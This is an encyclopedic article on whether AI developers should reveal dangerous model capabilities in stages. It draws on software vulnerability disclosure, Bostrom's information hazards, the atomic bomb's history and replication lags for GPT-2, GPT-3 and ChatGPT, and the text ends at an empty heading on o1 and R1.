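# Staged disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities: should developers show what a model can do before others can match it?

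## What does it mean to disclose a capability in stages?

Staged disclosure means revealing an AI model's dangerous capability step by step, first to chosen parties and then to the public once safeguards or defences are in place. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if people misused or lost control of the model, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Supporters want to give defenders time to prepare, and they fear that rivals will soon develop the same capability if they learn it is possible. Critics respond that people cannot guard against a danger they do not know about, and that a company deciding alone what to reveal is not accountable to anyone.

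Staged disclosure is an issue because developers are often the first to learn that a model has a dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes leading AI companies' commitments to test whether a model is nearing the point where it could enable catastrophic harm. When a test shows this in an unreleased model, the company's staff may be the only people who know. They have to decide whom to tell, what to tell them and when. According to *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, it was unclear what a developer should do at that point.

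### What a developer can reveal

A developer can reveal at least six different things about a capability. The least it can reveal is existence information, the knowledge that a model can do something, without the method. A demonstration adds proof, because an audience watches the model work or receives something that only the capability could have produced. Test scores show how often the model succeeds, on what range of targets and at what cost. The method is the prompts, tools or training that bring out the behaviour and, for an attack, the steps involved. Access lets outsiders use the model. The weights are the numerical parameters that make up the model, and anyone who downloads them can run it indefinitely, with no company able to refuse or monitor its use.

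Suppose, to invent a case, that in March a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can take control of the infusion pumps with which hospitals dose drugs, and that it manages this with pumps from most manufacturers. The developer might proceed like this:

| What the developer reveals | Who gets it first | When the public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | A government cyber agency and the pump makers, in March | September, once most makers have shipped fixes |
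| A demonstration | The makers' engineers, in April, on a pump in a laboratory | September, as a short film |
| Test scores | A government testing institute, in April | November, in the report that accompanies the model's release |
| The method | Each maker, in April, for its own pumps only | The following year, after hospitals have installed the fixes |
| Access to the model | A few hospital security teams, in May | November, with a filter that blocks requests about medical devices |
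| The weights | Nobody outside the company | Never |

Developers do not have to follow this order. A developer that publishes the weights of a model it has barely tested releases everything at once, including capabilities it does not know about. The levels also overlap. The hospital teams can measure their own scores from May onwards, and an outsider who sees a dozen pump makers ship urgent fixes in one summer can guess a good deal before September.

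Test scores are an awkward case because both regulators and competitors read them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that developers should report scores from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier scores show what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards, which regulators need to know to prepare. But competitors could react to the same reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers companies' use of their own unreleased models, warns that even a jump in the computing power a company gives to its internal AI research might lead rivals to start racing if they saw it. One option is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. Under *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum proposal about accidents and misuse, the public would learn whether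 access has stopped and who is investigating, while officials and independent evaluators would get a much fuller account.

### The norm, and what it asks for

Under the norm of staged disclosure, a developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model should let the public learn of it only after the developer has taken responsibility for the risks. The developer can still tell officials and those at risk much sooner. The norm sets no date for public disclosure, so the timing depends almost entirely on what "taken responsibility" means, and people could interpret that quite differently.

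On the least demanding reading, the developer has tested the model thoroughly and knows how far the capability goes. A stricter reading also requires working safeguards, such as a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests and weights that are hard to steal. Other readings might require the developer to warn the people whom the capability puts at risk, pay for the repairs they then have to make, or accept legal liability if harm follows anyway. The choice of reading affects when the developer can disclose. In the pump example, the developer has finished its testing and warnings by April. If it must also see the repairs through, it has to keep quiet until the slowest hospital has updated its last pump, which may take years.

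The norm seems to have no founding text. Holden Karnofsky came near it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment on "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it delays deployment or development until it does. Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. These conditions cover only deployment and storage, so a company could meet them fully and still announce the capability on the day it found it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a separate proposal from the Institute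 for AI Policy and Strategy, addresses who should hear early. It would route evidence through a clearing house to government agencies and others. Combining the two gives something close to the norm, but the combination is a reconstruction that neither text proposes.

Staged disclosure means gradually revealing what a model can do. It is easily confused with staged release, which means giving access to a model step by step, by size, user group or feature. OpenAI coined that usage when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. The forum post *Staged release* argues that the term has since become vague, because for a model that customers reach only through the company's servers, it can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a few users, or switching off some features. A developer can describe a capability in full without giving anyone access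 to the model, or sell the model to everyone without revealing what it can do. Timing a release by what rivals already have is a third practice. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* says that the company began to deploy its model Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Staged disclosure differs from permanent secrecy, in which the public never finds out what a model can do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives a simple example of why public knowledge matters. People can distrust photorealistic pictures if they know that image generators can produce them of any scene, and may otherwise be fooled. Staged disclosure also differs from a halt to development, which *Coordinated Pausing* considers as a joint response by several companies, because the company continues both development and its own use of the model.

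### Where the norm comes from

The practice of telling some people early comes from software security, where researchers and companies have argued for decades over when to publish a flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2001) recounted its history in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the vendor quietly and waited. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which opened in 1988 as a clearing house, verified reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix existed. Because the details stayed secret until then, vendors had no reason to hurry. They left many flaws unfixed for years, and some threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

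Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing every detail to everyone at once, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Vendors started to fix the flaws, but attackers also read Bugtraq. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red and Nimda, malicious programs built after researchers showed how the underlying flaws worked. Schneier replied that Culp was assuming the researcher who publishes a flaw is the first to find it, when attackers had sometimes known about it for months or years.

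Schneier's "window of exposure" is a useful way to picture the disagreement over publishing software flaws. If the danger from a flaw is plotted against time, the total exposure is the area under the curve. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when somebody writes a tool that exploits it, and falls, though never to zero, after the vendor issues a patch. Both sides want the area to be small. Supporters of secrecy try to keep the danger low by limiting who knows about the flaw, while supporters of publication try to shorten the period of danger by pressuring the vendor to fix it quickly. Which approach works better depends on how soon attackers would have found the flaw anyway and how long vendors delay repairs when the flaw isn't public.

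Most of the field settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and later tells the public, usually by a deadline. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* describes the process as repeatedly asking who else needs to know what, and when, until nobody needs to know anything more. Vendors called their preferred arrangement "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the word "responsible" as too subjective. In Microsoft's version the finder and the vendor try to agree on a timetable, and they may publish before a patch exists if attacks have begun.

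A vendor may miss an agreed deadline if nothing happens when it does. In 2000, CERT/CC addressed this by announcing that it would publish vulnerabilities after 45 days whether or not a patch was ready (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors decide how long fixes would take, and Project Zero (2019) described the results as uncompelling. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, while attackers were regularly finding the same flaws.

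Until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to ship a patch after Project Zero sent it a full technical report. If the vendor met that deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing, so that users had time to install it. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90 and none was due within a two-week grace period, Project Zero published anyway. *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) reports that Project Zero enforced its deadlines against large vendors: in January 2015 it released details of an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's software, and less than two weeks later it did the same to Apple.

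Project Zero reported in July 2025 that vendors had met the deadline in 95.5 per cent of 2,131 cases, and that 95 flaws had become public without a patch. The team maintains that those 95 gave attackers little help, since anyone skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a working attack could have found another way in. This is plausible, though it is the judgement of the people who run the policy. The speed of the repairs is harder to dispute. Schneier (2007) offered an economic explanation in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, arguing that because a flaw mostly hurts users, a vendor treats it as a public relations problem and acts when the publicity is about to get bad. On this account, early private warning works only as long as publication remains a credible threat.

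AI has put this arrangement under strain. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) list three conditions for it to work. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the vendor must patch it before others rediscover it, and working out an attack from the patch must take longer than users need to install the patch. All three are becoming harder to meet. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a 2026 case in which the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions, during which everyone told early would keep silent. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distribution had a patch ready.

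Project Zero changed its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) wrote that attackers can now derive an attack from a patch almost at once, which makes the extra 30 days pointless. The team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the flaw is patched, and will shorten the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The reduction is gradual because vendors warned that going straight to 30 days would expose users to flaws the vendors could not yet repair. Because of AI, the field that gave AI developers their model for delayed disclosure is now shortening its own delays.

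### Where the comparison breaks down

A browser's vendor can patch a flaw in it, but a dangerous capability often has no vendor and no patch. The pump example was an easy case because there were only a few dozen manufacturers to call. A model that finds flaws in all kinds of software affects everyone who makes or runs software, so the developer has to choose whom to help first. When Anthropic made this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) objected that a private company was deciding alone which critical infrastructure got defended first. For Karnofsky's weapons adviser, there is no vendor at all, because the weakness is in the human immune system, which no company can patch.

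The lack of a patch matters more than the lack of a vendor, because a patch marks the end of the wait. Unlike a repaired flaw, a capability stays in the model and probably turns up in the next one. The exceptions that software security makes for slow or partial repairs are therefore a better guide to AI capabilities than the ordinary 90 days. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows more than 45 days where the remedy is a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system. Project Zero waited 216 days before disclosing the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Even Schneier, while defending full disclosure, thought it wrong to publish flaws that nobody can easily fix in critical systems such as air traffic control. People settled each of these exceptions case by case.

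Staged disclosure of AI capabilities also has no outsider to enforce a deadline. When an outsider finds a software flaw, the vendor has to worry about what that person will do. An AI developer that discovers a capability in its own unreleased model is both finder and vendor, and if it says nothing, no one else can publish. If Schneier is right that private warnings work only under threat of publication, the AI version lacks what made staged disclosure work in software. The developer does have a motive to disclose, however. Schneier noted in 2001 that publishing a flaw is a play for publicity, often by somebody with a security product to sell, and saying that a model is too dangerous to release can also be good advertising.

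Finally, news that a machine can now do something most experts thought was years away reveals more than news that a piece of software has a flaw. In 2025, Project Zero began announcing within a week that it had reported a flaw, reasoning that all complex software has flaws and an attacker gains nothing useful from hearing of one more.

### Information that is itself a hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied terms for that difference. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Bostrom sorted such hazards partly by what gets passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be enough for a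 well-prepared team, which can work out the details itself. Bostrom added that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try to replicate it. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public, because an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and a prominent warning about one of them shortens the search.

Among the six levels, the method and the weights are data hazards, while information that the capability exists can be an idea hazard or an attention hazard. If nobody outside has thought of the capability, silence protects the idea, at least until someone else has it. If the idea is already in circulation, as the idea of using AI to find software flaws has been for years, silence can only keep attention away from it, and quietly notifying the right people may work nearly as well. The form of the announcement then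 matters a lot, because a technical note can draw much less attention than a press conference presenting the same facts.

Hiding information also creates an attention hazard. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt infers that the secret is worth having. A developer runs this risk if it announces that it is holding a model back but declines to explain why. Bostrom's paper catalogues such risks without trying to settle how large they are, how often the harms occur, or how they compare with the benefits of people knowing.

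## Why would showing a capability lead others to replicate it?

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the most important fact anyone could make public about atomic explosives was that they exist, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. The "half" was a guess, but supporters of staged disclosure rely on some version of this claim when they worry about replication. Replication here means that another party reaches the same capability by copying it, by following hints, or by doing its own work after learning that it is possible.

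Before a capability is demonstrated, the people who might try to build it don't know whether it is possible, and most have other projects that are more likely to succeed. The argument is that a demonstration removes that doubt. It usually narrows the search too, because it is hard to show a result convincingly without revealing something about how it was achieved. The people who control budgets, who are often more sceptical than researchers, become willing to spend, and a competitor that had been working at its own pace now has a rival to catch up with.

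### What an attempt is worth

Suppose an attempt costs 100 and success is worth 500. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected gain is $500p - 100$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 20 per cent. A rival that puts its chances at 10 per cent expects to lose 50, so it stays out. If a demonstration raises its estimate to 90 per cent, the rival expects to gain 350, so it tries. A rival that already put its chances at 80 per cent would have tried without the demonstration.

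The chance $p$ depends on whether anyone can reach the goal and, if so, whether this rival could. A demonstration shows that the goal can be reached, but it doesn't improve the rival's ability to reach it unless it also reveals part of the method. A weak group may therefore learn that something is possible and still have no reason to try. The table adds such a group, which would succeed only one time in ten at a task it knew to be feasible.

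| Rival | Chance of success, before and after the demonstration | Expected result, before and after | Does the demonstration change its decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able but doubtful | 10%, then 90% | −50, then +350 | Yes |
| Able and confident | 80%, then 90% | +300, then +350 | No |
| Doubtful and not very able | 1%, then 10% | −95, then −50 | No |

Hints work mainly by lowering the cost of finding a method that works. Suppose exactly one of ten candidate methods works and each trial costs 20. Trying them in random order takes 5.5 trials on average, at an average cost of 110. A hint that rules out eight of the nine that fail cuts the average to 1.5 trials and the cost to 30.

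Knowing only that a capability exists keeps people from giving up, though it doesn't rule out any of the ten methods. A team that starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them works should give the tenth only a 9 per cent chance after nine failures. If the team had seen a demonstration and was sure its list was complete, it would know that the tenth would work. Mathematicians get a similar benefit from knowing whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. A researcher whose open problem was solved by an AI model remarks in the blog post *Even more on AI and math* that it helped to know which way the problem would resolve.

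The model's results depend on its inputs. If an attempt costs 20 instead of 100, it is worth making at any chance of success above 4 per cent, and the doubtful rival goes ahead without waiting for a demonstration. The value of success can also change once somebody else has succeeded. If coming second is worth only 100, even a 90 per cent chance brings an expected loss of 10 at the original cost of 100, and a demonstration discourages rivals. With weapons, the value of success tends to rise instead, since a state usually wants a new weapon more once its enemy has one.

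### Fission and the bomb

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, and they published within weeks. A chain reaction would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough new neutrons to split others. In early 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues abroad to withhold their measurements so that Germany would not see them. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976) describes how the attempt failed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined to wait. They announced in March that fission did release neutrons, and in April they published an estimate of how many. Within days of the April paper, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the prospect of a new explosive.

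Even if publication prompted a rival, silence in Paris would probably have delayed that rival by months, and only if every other laboratory had kept quiet too. Two teams at Columbia University, one of them Szilard's own, detected the neutrons in the same weeks as the Paris group, and any well-equipped laboratory that had read Hahn and Strassmann could have done the same.

Secrecy worked better for methods. In 1940 American physicists began voluntarily withholding papers on fission, and Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured graphite for the German programme, probably with an impure sample, and got a discouraging result. The Germans relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's result set them back, because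 German officials also thought that sufficiently pure graphite would be too expensive.

The same censorship gave the Soviet Union existence information that no published paper had contained. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in early 1942 to see whether anyone had responded to a discovery of his. Nobody had, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

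Soviet intelligence already had better evidence than Flyorov's. From the autumn of 1941 its agents passed on British reports that a uranium bomb was feasible, and in 1943 Igor Kurchatov, who led the small Soviet project, learned from stolen documents that a reactor could produce plutonium, a second possible explosive. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. This was far more than a hint, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any of this, so espionage saved perhaps two or three years. It could not save more because the project was short of uranium for much of the time and had to wait for it to be mined.

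Hiroshima persuaded the Soviet leaders who controlled resources to commit them to a bomb. Kurchatov's physicists had needed little convincing. The leaders had received reports of the American project for nearly four years, but Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, suspected that some of the intelligence was disinformation, and the Soviet project stayed small. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee that could commandeer people and materials from the whole economy. The bombing also raised the stakes for the leaders, since the United States now had a weapon that the Soviet Union lacked. Nobody can say how much later Stalin would have acted without Hiroshima, so historians have no figure to compare with Holloway's estimate for espionage.

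Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described the main routes to a bomb and showed which ones the Americans had made work on an industrial scale, which shortened the list of candidate methods in the arithmetic above. It left out the design of the weapon and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. Soviet spies had already reported much of what it contained, but only Kurchatov and a few others could see their reports, whereas the Soviet government could translate the Smyth Report and give it to every engineer on the Soviet project. Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) gives the report considerable weight for that reason.

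Ten German nuclear scientists learned of the bomb with neither spies nor a programme of their own to resume. British intelligence was holding them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording them. They heard the news on the radio on the evening of 6 August 1945, and several at first refused to believe it. That night Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent of them, was still talking as if a bomb would need an enormous quantity of uranium. About a week later he gave the others a lecture that got the physics roughly right, as Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Hitler's Uranium Club* (1996). Historians dispute how much he had worked out during the war, and newspapers had supplied some details before the lecture. Even so, this is probably the closest thing to an experiment on Wiener's claim, and it fits the claim fairly well for theory, though knowing how a bomb works is still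 a long way from having one.

### Proofs that two parties found

Mathematics offers a cleaner test than nuclear bombs of whether showing a capability leads others to replicate it, because proving a theorem doesn't require scarce materials like uranium. In 2026 AI models settled several famous problems, and the companies that own them left an unusually detailed record of who knew what and when.

One of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to decide whether any setting of $n$ on–off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. Under ETH, every algorithm would need about $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c$ above zero. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's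 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm runs in roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, and that exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$.

Anthropic released its own refutation later the same day. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, dates the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, and says an internal Claude model found it with 14 million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes) and no human input. It describes the two results as independent and concurrent. We have only Anthropic's word for the date, but the circumstances support it. Anthropic had a full paper and a computer-checked proof ready within hours of OpenAI's, which would have been very hard to produce from scratch in that time.

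OpenAI may have made the same discovery at the same time. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 16 October too. The article cites no source for that date, but it relays a report in *Science* that an OpenAI team spent ten days rewriting an unreadable first version, which would place that version at about the same time. It also lists identical running times for the two papers' algorithms. Two models of similar strength, drawing on the same published mathematics, seem to have reached the same result without either company showing the other anything.

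The Navier–Stokes dispute a few weeks earlier is evidence for the opposite effect. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and made a breakthrough on 15 August. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the prize problem itself.

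In a passage quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI writes that on 1 September it heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. "Inspired by these rumors" and by a jump in the performance of an internal model, it set that model to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents reached their answer on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. On this account, the company had little more to go on than a rumour that solutions existed. The rumour was believable enough to help prompt the attempt, even though it was inaccurate about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had made progress on a related problem but had not yet solved the prize problem.

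Buckmaster thinks OpenAI learned more than that. The pair's strategy and OpenAI's solution both used smooth forcing, which means adding a gentle outside push to the fluid. He says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work, and that the company eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt only after that. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's sessions in Codex, the company's coding tool, where they had put all their drafts. He says he got no answer.

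*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to the pair's research. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company denied that its researchers or agents had accessed the mathematicians' private data, but at first could not rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI has since said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Nobody has produced evidence that the model was trained on the private drafts.

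OpenAI's account implies that a bare rumour was enough to start a successful attempt, while Buckmaster's implies that the rumour came with a hint that narrowed the list of methods. Both agree that the attempt began after the news arrived, which makes this perhaps the best documented recent case of existence information prompting an attempt. The size of the effect is less clear, because OpenAI had a new and much stronger model and would surely have tried it on famous problems before long. The rumour may have brought the attempt forward by only a few weeks.

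Cost may help explain why the two cases differ. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that OpenAI said at a press conference that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar Navier–Stokes effort, which used around 130 billion output tokens. At that rate, the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's ETH algorithm would cost less than $2,000. The comparison is crude, because the companies' prices differ and Anthropic's figure may leave out failed runs. Still, a company needs almost no encouragement to spend a few thousand dollars on a project, but might well want some before spending millions.

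Academics with access to the same model can converge as well. In July 2026 two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and eighteen minutes apart. Neither knew of the other, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, but both had heard the problem raised at the same talk in Berkeley earlier that month and learned there that it was worth working on. Both credited the same AI model with the central idea, although one team ran it through a system built to criticise its own solutions and the other, a single doctoral student, steered it by hand in two-hour stretches.

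These coincidences probably overstate how common convergence is, because the press reports when two proofs appear on the same afternoon but not when nobody else was close to a result. Every laboratory also has the famous open problems on its list, but not everything an AI model might turn out to be able to do.

### When the news makes a difference

Learning that a capability exists matters most to a rival that could replicate it, doubts that it is possible, and would have to spend heavily to find out. The Soviet leadership before Hiroshima fits that description, and OpenAI in early September 2026 fits at least part of it. The information makes little difference to a rival that was going to try anyway. If a developer's closest competitors have similar models and run similar tests, keeping quiet may gain only the time they need to discover the capability themselves. With ETH, that was somewhere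 between zero and ten days.

The risk of an announcement therefore depends on what its audience already knows. Suppose a developer announces that its model can break into hospital networks. Other leading developers already test their models for hacking skill, so they would learn little. But a criminal group that had not taken AI tools seriously might start paying for them. If nobody had thought to test for the capability, even the leading developers would learn a good deal from a one-sentence announcement.

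A developer usually can't tell whether its silence is holding everyone back or is pointless because rivals are only days behind. On 17 October Anthropic had a refutation of ETH and no public sign that OpenAI had one too, so it had little evidence either way. News of what AI models can do in general also spreads even when particular results stay secret. By October every leading laboratory knew from Navier–Stokes that AI models could settle famous problems, and that alone was a reason to try the next one on the list, whether or not Anthropic disclosed its ETH result.

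The effect of disclosing a method is easier to judge. Within two days of the ETH papers becoming public, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, each posted a simpler proof. A month later, Cook (2026) noted an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Those who followed could work from the algorithm, much as the Soviet designers could work from Fuchs's description. A developer that has to announce a dangerous capability can still withhold the method. Unless rivals are about to find the method themselves, withholding it is likely to slow them more than keeping the capability's existence secret would.

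## How quickly have rivals matched AI capabilities once they were shown?

AI developers have been showing the public new capabilities since at least 2019, and rivals have matched most of the famous ones. The replication lag, which is the time between the first public showing of a capability and its first match by another party, runs from a few weeks to almost two years in the best-documented cases. Much of that spread depends on what counts as a match, because another rich company usually matches a capability well before anyone publishes a comparable open-weight model, whose parameters people can download and keep.

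### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue for several paragraphs in the same style, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, says the gaps left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

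OpenAI withheld less of GPT-2 than the press coverage implied. Its February paper described the full model's design, how the company had gathered the training text, and the model's scores on standard tests, and it included samples of the output. OpenAI did not release the weights of the larger models, the training code or the training text. GPT-2 is therefore mostly a test of how long others take to match withheld weights when nearly everything else about a model is public.

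Public copies of the full-sized GPT-2 stayed scarce for about six months. By 20 August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as GPT-2. None of them had released a full-sized copy to the public. Some had deliberately followed OpenAI's example, including the team behind Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish his own replication, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff.

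Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, put a full-sized copy online for anyone to download. They had adapted Grover's published code, and *Wired* reported that the work took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google had given them free. Their release ended an informal understanding that five or more groups had kept for half a year.

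When OpenAI released its own full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or cases of such use. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could tune the model to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also conceded that motivated people could build such models without a release.

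Nine months without visible abuse could mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation looks better, since anyone who wanted the full-sized model could have used the Brown copy from August. Many researchers had suspected this from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) recorded a largely negative reaction among academics who work on language, who complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. The speed of the replications partly supports their view, because GPT-2 was a larger version of a design that OpenAI had published the year before.

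Staged release also requires the developer to keep the weights secure until it publishes them. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

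### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not release the weights but let selected users query the model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, examines GPT-3 and eight similar models to trace what happened next. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first openly available model to match GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. It was also the first successful explicit attempt to copy GPT-3.

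Meta's OPT-175B cost much less to develop than GPT-3, the model it copied. The best estimates put the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million and the total, including trial runs and preliminary experiments, at $49 million, though that total could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. The corresponding estimates for OPT-175B are $1.7 million and $6 million. Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25. Some of the saving must have come from two years of improvements in chips and software rather than from having GPT-3 as a guide.

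Cottier found that the main obstacle to replication was getting enough computing power, while open-source tools and the publicity around GPT-3 sped it up. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped to start in July 2020, illustrates both findings. Seeing what GPT-3 could do convinced its members that an open version was worth attempting, and they started within weeks. But they lacked the hardware to match it, and by February 2022 the largest model they had been able to train had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

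DeepMind did not publish its work on Gopher until December 2021, a year after training the model, and OpenAI had also waited before publishing GPT-3. Both companies apparently waited partly to hold off wide access until people understood the harms better. The delays probably slowed the spread of large language models significantly, because GPT-3 prompted so much imitation and the Gopher paper contained further lessons about training at that scale.

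### ChatGPT and the unreleased Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to its statement of core views, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told *Time* in 2024 that he suspected this was the right decision but didn't think it was clear-cut. One worry was that releasing the model would set off a race.

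OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up in five days. The *New York Times* reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". Three rivals introduced their own chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, Baidu presented a Chinese chatbot two days later, and Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. In December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch, the French company Mistral published Mixtral, an open-weight model that it reported matched or beat the model behind the free version of ChatGPT on most benchmarks.

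Google and Anthropic can't have learned much from ChatGPT about what was technically possible. Anthropic already had Claude, and Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 without opening it to the public. They did learn how many people wanted such a product. In the expected-value terms used earlier, ChatGPT raised the value of success but barely changed its probability. The three-and-a-half-month lag was mostly the time they took to turn existing models into products.

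The unreleased Claude is also a rare example of a capability that rivals matched without seeing it. Anthropic kept quiet about it for six to nine months before OpenAI released something similar. That is a short time if the purpose was to stop others from building a chatbot. But if a public launch set off the race, Anthropic may have delayed the race by those months and given people working on safety that much more time.

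### o1 and R1

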